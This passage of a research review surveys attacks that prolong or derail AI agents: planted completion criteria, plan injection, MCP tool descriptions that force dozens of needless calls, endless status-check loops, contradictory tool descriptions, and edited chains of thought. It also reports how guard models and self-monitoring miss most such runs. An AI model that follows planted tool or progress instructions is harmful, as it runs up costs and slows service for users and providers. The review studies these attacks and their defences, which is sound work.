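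The order worked far less well when it came from outside the user's request. Zhang and colleagues also built an email agent and an agent for analysing data files, and an order in the user's request made them loop in 90% and 85% of tests, respectively. The rates were 20% and 0% when the order came in an incoming email or a data file, and planting it in the agents' memory had no effect on either. These 2024 agents were therefore fairly resistant to the kind of attacker Xu and colleagues have in mind, at least when the attacker simply gave an order.

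The success of plan injection is consistent with the failure of attacks through memory a year earlier, because agents use the two kinds of stored text differently. The memory in *Breaking Agents* held old conversations, which the agents ignored when the current task did not need them, whereas Agent-E's planner consults its plan after every step.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to inspect the requests before acting on them. When asked whether a request was harmful or broke the rules, the models flagged every attempt to steal data but none of the orders to loop. When asked about deliberate malfunction, they flagged 20% of the full requests that contained a looping order. Repeating an action is not obviously dangerous, and a false progress report would probably look even more innocent.

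### Defences

Warning the agent about untrusted text helps against some of these attacks. Patlan and colleagues marked retrieved web content as data and added safety guidelines to the agents' instructions. Without these defenses, prompt injection and plan injection each extracted private data in more than 80% of runs. The defenses sharply reduced prompt injection, but plan injection still succeeded at the 46% and 63% rates given above. The markers covered only web content, while the altered plan was part of the agent's own records. Xu and colleagues did not test their texts against such warnings.

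Another defence is to decide what counts as completion before the agent reads any outside text. For the town hall search, the harness could record that the answer must be one year, taken from a statement about the death of the architect named on the town hall's page. A planted note could still cast doubt on the year, but it could not add a requirement. Xu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a similar defence in which a separate module checks the agent's progress against objective criteria before allowing it to continue.

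The closest evidence comes from Liu's certificates, which tie each part of an answer to evidence in the record. A trusted list, which the agent cannot edit during the run, sets out the required answers and permitted calculations. In one test on 288 records in which the agent had not properly completed its task, the certificate rule accepted none as complete, while a language model that read the full record accepted 56. The language model also rejected 18 of 36 sound records.

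A second test measured unnecessary work more directly. In 66 runs, the agent started with all the evidence it needed. The language model reviewing the record still made it continue in 21 of them, while the certificate rule never did. A second model is therefore a doubtful safeguard against needless steps, even without an attacker. The certificate rule used an average of 4,653 more tokens per run than a simpler controller, costing about a quarter of a cent.

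But Liu was trying to prevent agents from stopping too early, and none of the faults in the tests was a planted reason to continue. The program checks a certificate only when the agent submits one, and an agent that believes its work is unfinished would not submit one. The harness would therefore have to run the check itself after each step and end the run once the evidence was complete. The tasks were also all synthetic questions with exact answers. A certificate shows only that the answer matches the record, so an answer taken from a page with a false year of death would still pass.

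The rule about useless results in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* could have shortened the search for distances between capitals, where the agent kept opening pages that lacked the table it needed. The harness can apply the rule with little overhead by checking the judgements in the agent's reasoning. The researchers chose their threshold for simulated sources that recovered after at most three failures, so other settings would need a different one. The rule would also miss planted text that sends the agent to useful but unnecessary sources.

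Patlan and colleagues recommend protecting plans from corruption by isolating the agent's memory and guaranteeing its integrity, but they did not build such a system. A harness could store a digital fingerprint of the plan and stop if the plan no longer matched it. The fingerprint would have to be stored where the attacker could not change it, and it would not help if the planner had read a malicious page before writing the plan.

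*PlanGuard* (2026) proposes checking whether an agent's actions are consistent with a plan. The check targets attacks that make an agent call an unrelated tool, or call the right tool with harmful settings. It could stop an agent from sending an address to a stranger during a recipe search. It is less suited to termination poisoning, in which the agent uses the right tool for a relevant but unnecessary search.

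## Loops that run through tools and program code

Termination poisoning works only if the agent accepts a false claim about its progress. Someone who controls a tool can prolong a run more directly, for example by making the tool return its result only after six calls. The agent often cannot finish without that result, so it has to keep calling the tool.

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server supplies each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted arguments, and returns the results of calls. Whoever runs the server therefore controls text that the model reads.

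### The right result after unnecessary calls

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered MCP servers so that simple tasks took many tokens but still ended correctly. They edited only the text accompanying each tool and left its function and final result unchanged. For example, a unit conversion normally takes one call, but the altered tool replies that the work is in progress and needs another call. Each call must also include a long filler argument that the model must write out in full. If the model abbreviates it, the server requests a correction and does not count the call. After a set number of valid calls, the server returns the result that the original tool would have given immediately.

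The attacker controls only the server and cannot change the user's request, the model or the harness. The attack starts when the agent chooses the tool for a legitimate reason.

A cap on the length of each response does not stop this. A cap of $M$ tokens limits an attack on a single response to $M$ output tokens, but a run with $n$ responses can still produce up to $nM$. Zhou and colleagues set $M$ at 16,384 and used about six tool calls, which allows roughly 98,000 tokens. Average output under attack ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens, or about 9,500 to 15,000 per call, so a typical response stayed below the cap.

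They tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 on two benchmarks of tool use. The results for the first, ToolBench, were:

| Model | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Increase | Correct without attack | Long run and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
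| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The headline figure of 658× comes from Mistral Large on the second benchmark, BFCL, where its output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. This is the largest ratio for any combination of model and benchmark, even though its output under attack was the shortest, because the model normally writes so little.

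The last column counts only runs that were both long and correct, and its values are 2 to 14 percentage points below the normal success rate. Some of that difference may come from correct runs in which the attack failed, so the attack may have spoiled fewer answers than the full difference.

Zhou and colleagues refined the wording with an automated search, but a hand-written version already produced 33,000 to 71,000 tokens on average. The hand-written version led to both a long run and a correct answer in 50% to 89% of cases, compared with 76% to 96% for the refined version.

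The attack also slows the server for other users. A server stores intermediate values for the text it is processing in memory called the KV cache. Peak use of this cache, typically below 1%, rose to between 35% and 74%, and an unrelated workload on the same server ran at about half its normal speed.

The model's review of its own behaviour and two guard models that read the whole run each flagged fewer than 3% of attacked runs. The same monitors often flagged OverThink's decoy problems, although the guardrails that Kumar and colleagues tested had flagged none. This may be because Zhou and colleagues put the decoys in the user's request instead of a retrieved page and showed the guard models the whole run.

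These tests used a simulated agent, tools that returned placeholder results, and tasks that needed only one tool. A real agent with several tools might switch to another one, which these tests could not show.

### How the history adds to the cost

Zhou and colleagues counted only the tokens that the models wrote, but a model also rereads the history each time it runs. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and user request, and each call and its reply add 1,000. In a run with $k$ tool calls, the model runs $k+1$ times, the last time to write its answer. In total it reads

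$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}(2000+1000i)=2000(k+1)+500k(k+1)$$

tokens. That is 5,000 tokens for one call, 77,000 for ten and 252,000 for twenty. Doubling the number of calls from ten to twenty more than triples the reading.

If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for rereading stored text, the twenty-call run costs the same as 45,000 tokens at full price, and the one-call run the same as 3,200. The twenty-call run then costs 14 times as much, although it reads 50 times as many tokens.

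An attacker can also lengthen each reply, which increases the cost of every later step. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes this as a form of "denial of wallet", an attack intended to run up someone's bill.

### A truthful tool that keeps an agent waiting

The progress reports from the altered servers in *Beyond Max Tokens* are false, because the result is available from the start. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which the tool's replies are accurate. The attack targets business software sold by subscription, where the provider pays for the agent's tokens and a customer can use more than the subscription covers.

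The attacker is a customer who also submits a tool for the provider to approve. The tool reports whether a background job, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished. The attacker then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the job is complete before stopping. If other changes keep arriving, the job may never catch up, and the agent keeps checking after it has finished the original task.

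In one simulation, a new change arrived every three seconds, but the directory took four seconds to apply each one. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, had to create a channel and post a message within 40 turns. Yu and colleagues varied what happened to the background job and report these medians:

| Background job | All tool calls | Status checks |
|---|---|---|
| No new changes | 5 | 1 |
| Ten changes, then no more | 37 | 33 |
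| Changes keep arriving | 40 (turn limit reached) | 36 |
| Changes keep arriving, but the tool checks only those present at the first check | 22 | 18 |

A simple repair for the problem in the last row might be to give the job a fixed set of changes to process, so that it can finish even on a busy system. It may not finish if it has to continue until no changes are outstanding.

On this task, the attack needed both the added request and the status tool. Without the request, the agent never used the tool and finished in four calls. With the request but no status tool, it finished in seven. But a tool description that encourages status checks can have some effect without the request. On customer-support tasks, four models made 1.6 to 3.6 times as many calls when a tool with such a description reported unfinished work as when it reported that the work was complete.

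When Yu and colleagues raised the limit for the channel task to 200 iterations, Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3-Super both went from 5 calls to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 5 calls to 26 and stopped before the limit. The 40× increase for the first two models is therefore the limit divided by the normal number of calls. The researchers selected the tasks and, for several of them, reported the largest count recorded, so these results do not show what a typical customer could achieve.

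The effect on cost is also uncertain. In 12 runs with two models, the median number of tokens read and written was 8.7 times normal. Yu and colleagues estimated that it would be 1.62 times normal if the repeated history were counted only once. A status check adds little new text, so most of the increase came from rereading, and the bill would depend heavily on the price of stored text.

A provider that reviews the tool and the request separately may approve both. Five scanning methods flagged none of 22 status tools, while one research detector flagged three and another flagged one. Reviews of the requests were inconsistent. The same model scored one wording 0.40, 0.70 and 0.75 in three attempts, and the wording needed 0.7 to pass.

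An employee could cause this loop by accident by asking an agent to wait until a busy directory has finished synchronising. Ordinary software needs almost no computing power to check a job's status repeatedly, so the harness could do the checking and run the model again only when the status changes.

### Tool descriptions that contradict each other

Some agents write one program that calls several tools, instead of calling them one at a time. The program runs outside the model's context and returns only its final result, so intermediate results do not accumulate in the history. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs using three GPT models and found that writing a program reduced tokens and turns. But when the program fails, the model reads the error, writes a new version and runs it.

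One of their attacks turned this repair process into a loop. The description of a tool that opened a database connection required the agent to call a second tool immediately afterwards, supposedly to validate the connection, but the second tool invalidated it. The user's query then failed, and the model wrote another program that followed the same instructions and failed in the same way.

Felendler and colleagues call this an infinite loop and found it with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They do not report how many attempts the models made, and the design they describe includes a retry limit, which should end such a loop. The result is better evidence that these older models failed to work out the contradiction than that the agents would have run forever.

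Agents that write programs and agents that call tools one at a time were both vulnerable to the loop. The researchers consider it worse in agents that write programs, because when an agent calls tools one at a time, a person who is watching can intervene between failed attempts.

A developer could create the same problem by changing one tool and forgetting to update another's description. As a defence, Felendler and colleagues had a separate model inspect tool descriptions for suspicious instructions before the agent wrote any code. They report that their defences blocked every attack they demonstrated, but they did not test attackers who knew about the defences. The inspection might also miss two innocent-looking descriptions that conflict only when the agent follows both.

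### Loops that developers build by accident

Users of frameworks, the software libraries for building agents, have reported loops that involved no attacker. Hou and colleagues cite two such reports on the code-hosting site GitHub but give no costs for either. A 2024 report describes an infinite loop in CrewAI involving a setting that lets agents delegate work to one another. A 2026 report describes a LangGraph agent that looped until it reached the framework's recursion limit.

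They built a program called IAL-Scan to find these faults in source code before anyone runs the agent. It looks for a feedback path, a route through the program on which the result of one step can lead back to the same step. A path is a problem if it can repeatedly call models or tools, or keep enlarging the history, with no effective bound. The search has five stages:

1. IAL-Scan translates each project into a common format that records its loops, model calls, tool calls, history updates, exits and limits. This is necessary because frameworks express the same behaviour in different ways, and a repeated path may not look like a loop in the code.
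2. It connects these parts in a dependence graph, where an arrow from one part to another means that the first can lead to the second.
3. It finds groups of parts in which every part can lead to every other. These groups contain the feedback paths.
4. It discards harmless repetition, such as code that reads a list page by page, and checks whether a bound covers each remaining path.
5. GPT-5.5 reviews the uncertain cases and removes those it judges to be false alarms.

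The program in the bisheng project keeps calling the model as long as the model requests web searches. Its graph contains a path from the loop to the model call, then to a history update, and back to the loop. IAL-Scan records the exit from this loop but does not count it as a bound, because the model controls it. The code also contains a break statement, but it ends only the inner loop that handles the tool calls in one reply. The outer loop can then call the model again with a longer history.

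A numerical limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose a writing agent may take at most ten turns per draft, and a second model sends back each unsatisfactory draft. The number of drafts may still be unlimited. IAL-Scan therefore checks whether a limit exists and which path it covers.

Unlimited retries were the most common fault, accounting for 17 of the 68 confirmed cases. Another 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved conversations between agents with no limit on turns. One case was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty reply, the program added a request for a real answer to the history and called the model again, with no limit on attempts.

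### What the scan may have missed

IAL-Scan examined 6,549 public Python projects and found 340 candidate loops in 264 of them. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 of the reports, in 47 projects. This is a precision of 91.9% (68/74), which does not account for any failures that IAL-Scan did not report.

Hou and colleagues estimated how many failures IAL-Scan missed by running two other detectors on the 264 projects that had candidates. One was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the other used GPT-5.5 to read files one at a time. Using both, the researchers found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. By that count, IAL-Scan found 68 of 75 known failures, or 91%.

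The true share is probably lower. Nobody ran the other detectors on the 6,285 projects where IAL-Scan found no candidates, and those projects may contain kinds of loop that IAL-Scan does not recognise. The other detectors also missed many known failures. Codex missed 18 of the 68 and hit a time or error limit in 75 projects, and the file-by-file method read only 12,958 of 34,634 files.

The GPT-5.5 stage is another source of error. Two repeat runs produced the same 340 candidates, but GPT-5.5 kept only 64 of the 68 confirmed failures in one run and 60 in the other. Hou and colleagues describe checking by hand only the 74 reports and the other detectors' extra alerts, so the 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 discarded in the main run may include real failures.

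They also confirmed the failures by reading the code, without having to make an agent loop. A model that can request web searches forever may nearly always stop after two or three, so the 68 cases show where a loop could occur but not how often one does. The scan also excludes stalls that depend on the meaning of the text, such as those caused by termination poisoning.

In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which users exhaust an agent's resources through its ordinary functions, such as downloading files. They attribute the weakness to a lack of comprehensive controls on resource use. The 20 agent applications from their experiments are published, but only researchers who pass a review can obtain the prototype detector, AgentDoS.

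### Limits on the whole run

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide default limits covering the whole repeated path, including any handover to another agent. They also advise developers to limit retries, running time and history size.

A turn limit restricts how often the model runs, but a program the model writes can send many requests within one turn. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 could interact with its environment at most 60 times, but it sent about 2,700 requests to the simulated apps, compared with 29 normally. That is about 45 requests per interaction, probably because the model wrote code that repeated a status check. Operators need a separate limit on requests or running time for such programs.

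Zhou and colleagues tested limits on the total tokens and tool calls in a session. These capped usage, but the attack still succeeded with most models because it adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible. With a limit of 20,000 output tokens per session, a task that normally takes Llama 3.3 about 260 tokens could still use 77 times as many and return the right answer.

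## How far inserted or edited reasoning steers a model

A model can in principle discount a misleading tool result because it comes from outside the model. Text placed inside the chain of thought is harder to discount because the model continues it as if it were its own. Researchers have inserted such text both to make models follow instructions better and to mislead them. Their findings seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, models recovered from nearly every planted error, while in another they copied a wrong total that the steps above it contradicted.

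### Why a model continues text it did not write

A reasoning model chooses each token of its chain of thought from the request and all the reasoning so far. In the notation of *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), if $x$ is the request and $r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}$ are the reasoning tokens so far, the next token is

$$r_i = \mathrm{LM}([x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}]).$$

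The model then writes its answer in the same way, from $x$ and the complete chain. The formula has no term for who wrote a token. If someone replaces the fifth token, the model calculates the sixth exactly as it would if it had chosen the replacement itself.

The only signs of who wrote a piece of reasoning are in the text itself. Special markers separate the user's message from the reasoning, but anything after the opening marker counts as reasoning, whoever wrote it. Style is another sign. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, and the classifiers could tell a paraphrased chain of thought from an original one with up to 99.6% accuracy. The activations therefore carry information about an unfamiliar style, but the model may not use it. The test also doesn't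 show whether a model can report that someone changed its reasoning.

### Who can write into the reasoning

The most direct way to steer a model through its reasoning is for the caller to prefill the start of its chain of thought. In the town hall search, a prefill could state that the architect died in 1911. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also insert text later in the chain, because they control all the text the model receives.

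An attacker without that access may still be able to edit the stored conversation between turns, for example by changing the year in an earlier thought. The attacks on Agent-E's stored plan needed the same kind of access.

Someone writing a web page can only produce text that resembles reasoning, such as a paragraph that compares two dates and picks the wrong one. The model reads this text in a tool result, outside its chain of thought. It may still adopt the conclusion, but the markers around the tool result identify the text as outside material.

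Attackers can also steer a model's reasoning through training. *Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a backdoor can make a model write a chain of thought the attacker has chosen whenever a trigger appears.

### What commercial interfaces prevent

An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends prefilling Claude's visible answer to enforce a format or skip a preamble. Newer models can reject prefills. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, Databricks user cormierjohn posted an error from a request to Claude Opus 4.7: the model does not support prefill, and the conversation must end with a user message.

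The reasoning has stronger protection. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, callers never receive Claude's raw chain of thought. They receive a summary or an empty field, plus a signature containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When Claude uses tools, the caller has to return both unmodified with the tool results, and the server rebuilds the reasoning from the signature. The server ignores any text a caller writes into the empty field.

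A caller could still replay genuine reasoning in a different conversation. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Extended thinking*, described the signature as a way to verify that Claude had generated the block, and AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes it the same way for Claude models on Amazon's platform. Proof of authorship does not show which instructions Claude was following at the time, so reasoning from a conversation that allowed Claude to delete files could reappear, with a valid signature, in one that forbade it.

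Anthropic now ties each reasoning block to the conversation that produced it. The interface checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and all earlier messages are unchanged. If any of them has changed, it returns an error, or drops the affected reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

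Anthropic's main aim with the check is to stop rivals from training models on Claude's reasoning. A user who edited the conversation before an encrypted reasoning block could get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents. Anthropic's developer guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, adds that the check prevents anyone from replaying reasoning under different, possibly adversarial, instructions.

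The check should also expose some tampering with stored conversations, although Anthropic does not present it as a defence against that. If a malicious browser extension changed an early message, every later block of reasoning would fail the check. But only the reasoning is signed, and Anthropic lets callers remove all of it while keeping the messages and tool calls. An attacker who can rewrite the whole history could therefore delete the reasoning and change the rest. A harness that replaces old messages with a plain-text summary also creates unsigned text that the model will rely on.

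OpenAI also encrypts reasoning. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* advises developers to give the model access to its earlier reasoning. An optional setting returns an encrypted version of the reasoning tokens for use in later turns, according to the definition quoted in a forum thread, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*. These protections don't apply to open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

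### Inserting guidance on purpose

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* tests a helpful use of prefill called Thinking Intervention. The technique usually adds a short instruction to the start of the chain, phrased as the model's own intention. For example, if the user asks for an itinerary without commas, the chain starts by saying that the model will avoid commas.

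The researchers tested the method on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points for the 7B version of R1-Distill-Qwen, 5.0 for the 14B version, 6.7 for the 32B version and 3.0 for QwQ-32B. But repeating the instruction in the request achieved much of the same benefit. The 32B version scored only 1.9 points higher with the method than with repetition.

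A second benchmark, SEP, is closer to indirect prompt injection. Each item contains a main task and data with an unrelated instruction hidden in it. The inserted guidance was to follow instructions in the task and ignore any in the data. The figures below are the percentages of hidden instructions each model ignored.

| Model | No guidance | Reminder in the request | Guidance in the reasoning | Both |
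|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

Guidance in the reasoning did slightly better than a reminder in the request on two models, equally well on one and worse on QwQ-32B. Using both worked best every time and hardly changed performance on the main task, but even the best combination let a third of the hidden instructions through. The 7B model probably scored high because it is less capable and may fail to carry out a hidden instruction even when it tries.

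The researchers explain the effect through attention. While reasoning, the model attended mostly to its own chain of thought and much less to the request, so a sentence in the chain had more influence on what followed. Their comparison of attention maps suggests this explanation but doesn't prove that attention caused the improvement.

Two further comparisons used a benchmark on safe behaviour. Guidance inserted in the middle or near the end of the chain worked less well than guidance at the start, possibly because the model had already settled on a course of action. Changing the wording from "I" to "you" made little difference, so position seems to matter more than grammatical person. The change should have weakened the effect if models relied on the first person to recognise their own thoughts.

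### An altered figure in a calculation

Suppose a model is calculating 47 × 36. Its chain of thought contains three steps:

1. 47 × 30 = 1,410
2. 47 × 6 = 282
3. 1,410 + 282 = 1,692

Suppose a model is multiplying 47 by 36 and has worked out that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282. Someone then changes 282 to 292 and deletes the last step. If the model continues from there, it adds the two numbers correctly but gets 1,702 instead of 1,692. To find the mistake, it has to redo 47 × 6 or check the result in another way. For example, 36 is a multiple of 9, so the digits of the product must add up to a multiple of 9, but those of 1,702 add up to 10.

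If someone changes only the total, from 1,692 to 1,702, and leaves the intermediate results intact, the error should be easier to catch, because a single addition reveals it. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often accepted such a total anyway, which it calls "Compromising Thought".

The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 solve a problem, then changed one or more digits in the results at the ends of its calculations and kept the steps. They gave the original question and the altered reasoning to DeepSeek-R1 and four other models, presenting the reasoning as the model's earlier thinking. Because the reasoning was ordinary text in the prompt, not a prefill, the experiment resembles an edited transcript or a retrieved document more than direct access to the chain of thought.

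In one case, DeepSeek-R1 reworked the problem 38,697,082 × 4,133,991 and correctly reached a running total of 159,973,350,017,180, with only 38,697,082 left to add. The correct sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote 159,973,389,714,262, the altered total from the prompt, which is one million too high.

Cui and colleagues scored each response with

$$r = \frac{D_T}{2D_T - D_C},$$

where $D_T$ is the number of altered digits and $D_C$ the number that the model adopted. A model that adopts none scores 0.5, and one that adopts all of them scores 1. If the researchers change four digits and the model adopts two, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

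The results for word problems, with one digit changed in each, were:

| Model | No warning | Warned about errors | Warned, with the opening of the answer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No result |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | No result |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The researchers tried two warnings. One said the reasoning might contain errors, and the other said it did and told the model to ignore it. Both gave the same scores. The last column shows the results when the researchers also prefilled the visible answer with text that makes the model start afresh. This was the most effective remedy overall, but on long multiplications DeepSeek-R1 sometimes avoided the altered digits and made a new mistake. In one answer, it left out the final addition.

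There were only six word problems, so the differences between models are rough estimates. On the separate arithmetic problems, the changes noticeably affected all five models, including o3-mini, which had resisted every change in the word problems when given no warning. Changing more digits generally made the models more likely to detect the changes, probably because this moved the total further from the correct one.

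Unlike most of the attacks in earlier sections, this one can make a run shorter. Models that accepted the altered total checked it briefly and stopped, in some cases cutting their reasoning time by more than 60%. A monitor that flags unusually long reasoning would miss these runs.

Cui and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked through a word problem in its chain of thought and then returned an empty answer. In their abstract, they attribute this to the tampering, but their later analysis suggests that simply supplying the reasoning could cause it, because it also happened very often when they gave the model its own unaltered reasoning for the question. It rarely happened with plain arithmetic, and they could not explain why.

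If the model in an agent returns an empty answer, a harness that stops when the model makes no tool call would end the run with nothing to report. A harness that retries after every empty reply, like the NVIDIA assistant with unlimited retries, could keep calling the model.

### Seven edits to unfinished reasoning

Von Recum and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and edited the chain of thought directly. They used nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model had already solved. They cut each chain at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits and had the same model continue the edited chain eight times. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

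Two of the edits were meant to be harmless: a correct next step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were meant to mislead, with a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

The models usually recovered, whichever edit the researchers made. Edits near the start did more damage than later ones, and the smallest model was the least reliable. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it was meant to preserve the content.

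The models differed widely in accuracy after repeated errors. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, starting 30% of the way through the chain, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. After one wrong step, eight of the nine models were still right at least 94% of the time. After five, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B were right 99.1% of the time and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 84.9%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

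The edits don't explain all of the smallest model's failures, because it had solved each problem once but might have failed some of them on a second attempt without any interference. In another test, recovery depended mostly on which model finished the problem. The smallest model recovered in 67.1% of cases when it continued edited chains from the much stronger QwQ-32B, hardly more than the 65.3% for its own chains. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued the smallest model's edited chains.

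Models usually needed extra reasoning to recover. The table shows how much the length of the chain changed, excluding the inserted text. It lists Phi-4-reasoning-plus separately, which behaved very differently from the others.

| Edit | Median of the other eight models | Range of those eight | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +5% | 0% to +14% | +404% |
| Paraphrase | −40% | −62% to +238% | +331% |
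| Random characters | +14% | +6% to +111% | +502% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +141% | +53% to +665% | +625% |
| Wrong step | +15% | +9% to +32% | +390% |
| Invented fact | +19% | +11% to +66% | +392% |
| Unrelated chain of thought | +33% | +21% to +146% | +441% |

Phi-4's chains became at least four times as long after every edit, even when the inserted step was correct, so the interruption itself probably matters more for this model than the inserted content. Phi-4 also distorts the averages. Von Recum and colleagues report that noise can lengthen reasoning by more than 200%, which is true of the nine-model average for Wikipedia text but of only two individual models. Most models needed little extra reasoning to repair a wrong step but much more after an irrelevant paragraph.

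### Doubt as a means of recovery

After most edits, the models expressed doubt and then returned to the problem. In one case, a Wikipedia passage about slavery interrupted a puzzle about a two-digit number, and the model wrote that the passage was off topic and resumed the puzzle. A classifier labelled 15.3% of sentences in unedited chains as expressing doubt. The share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

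Paraphrasing, by contrast, removed many expressions of doubt, leaving them in 6.8% of sentences. The models kept to this more confident style afterwards, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the loss of doubt made the models less accurate. That is plausible, but some paraphrases also changed the content. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of the sampled paraphrases in mathematics and 92% in logic to be equivalent to the originals, so lost details may explain part of the decline.

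To test the effect of doubt more directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit to the logic problems. This helped most when an unrelated chain of thought appeared 10% of the way through, raising the average recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points. Without "Wait", the models must have failed on at least a fifth of those cases, so they were less robust there than the general description of them suggests. After a wrong step or an invented fact, the gain was about one point or less.

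Von Recum and colleagues suggest training models to express more doubt after a disturbance. This could make models more likely to loop, because expressions of doubt also accumulate before loops, and the Deadlock Attack kept models from finishing by making them write "Wait" after every sentence. A model also needs to stop expressing doubt once it has checked the disputed step.

### When models repair errors and when they defer

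The results seem to conflict largely because the researchers changed different things. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted unfinished reasoning, so the model still had work to do and could run into a contradiction. Cui and colleagues supplied a finished solution with a wrong result, so the model had little to do except check or accept it. The altered totals were also very close to the correct ones, whereas the invented facts were often plainly false.

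This would also explain why late edits did little damage in one study while altered endings did a lot in the other. A model has often found the correct answer by 90% of the way through a chain, and a wrong step added afterwards does not erase it, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced the result itself.

The models differ as well, and no model appears in both studies. Among the open-weight models, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B repaired nearly every wrong step, while the 1.5B model often failed to do so. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao generally followed altered results, while o1 and o3-mini did so less often, at least on word problems. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

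The evidence for recovery is much stronger than the evidence for deference, because it comes from about 2.9 million continuations rather than a few arithmetic tasks and six word problems. But the recovery evidence covers wrong steps, not wrong results. Neither team changed the stated result inside a model's own chain of thought on a large set of problems, which a direct comparison would require.

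For an agent, a altered result may be a more serious risk than a false remark inserted earlier in its reasoning. If someone inserts a false remark about the architect early in the town hall search, the agent still has pages to read that could contradict it. But if someone changes the year in the agent's notes after it has found the answer, the agent only has to report that year.

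## Whether models notice that their reasoning was altered

If the town hall agent could tell that someone had changed the year in its notes, it could look the year up again. To test for this kind of awareness, researchers can ask a model whether it wrote a passage, see whether it objects without being asked, or have it explain its answer and check whether the explanation mentions the inserted text. A model may pass one of these tests and fail another.

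### Asking a warned model

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They warned each model that someone might have modified its chain of thought, edited a random half of the chains, and asked the model to answer yes or no on whether its chain had been modified. The 428 questions came from three benchmarks covering graduate-level science, a mix of academic subjects, and competition mathematics.

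In one version of the test, the model judged whether a completed chain had been altered. The researchers had deleted its second half, replaced it with another model's chain for the same problem, or inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest. In another version, the model received only the first half of a chain, which the researchers might have replaced, paraphrased or interrupted with the rainforest sentence. It then finished the reasoning, answered the question and made the same judgment.

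Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Even when half the chain was missing, most results on the science and mixed-subject questions were no better than chance. The models did best with the rainforest sentence. They were generally no better at judging a chain they had continued themselves than at judging a completed one.

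These accuracy figures leave out something an operator would need to know. If $h$ is the share of edited chains that a model flags and $f$ is the share of intact chains that it flags by mistake, its accuracy in this test is

$$\frac{h + (1 - f)}{2}.$$

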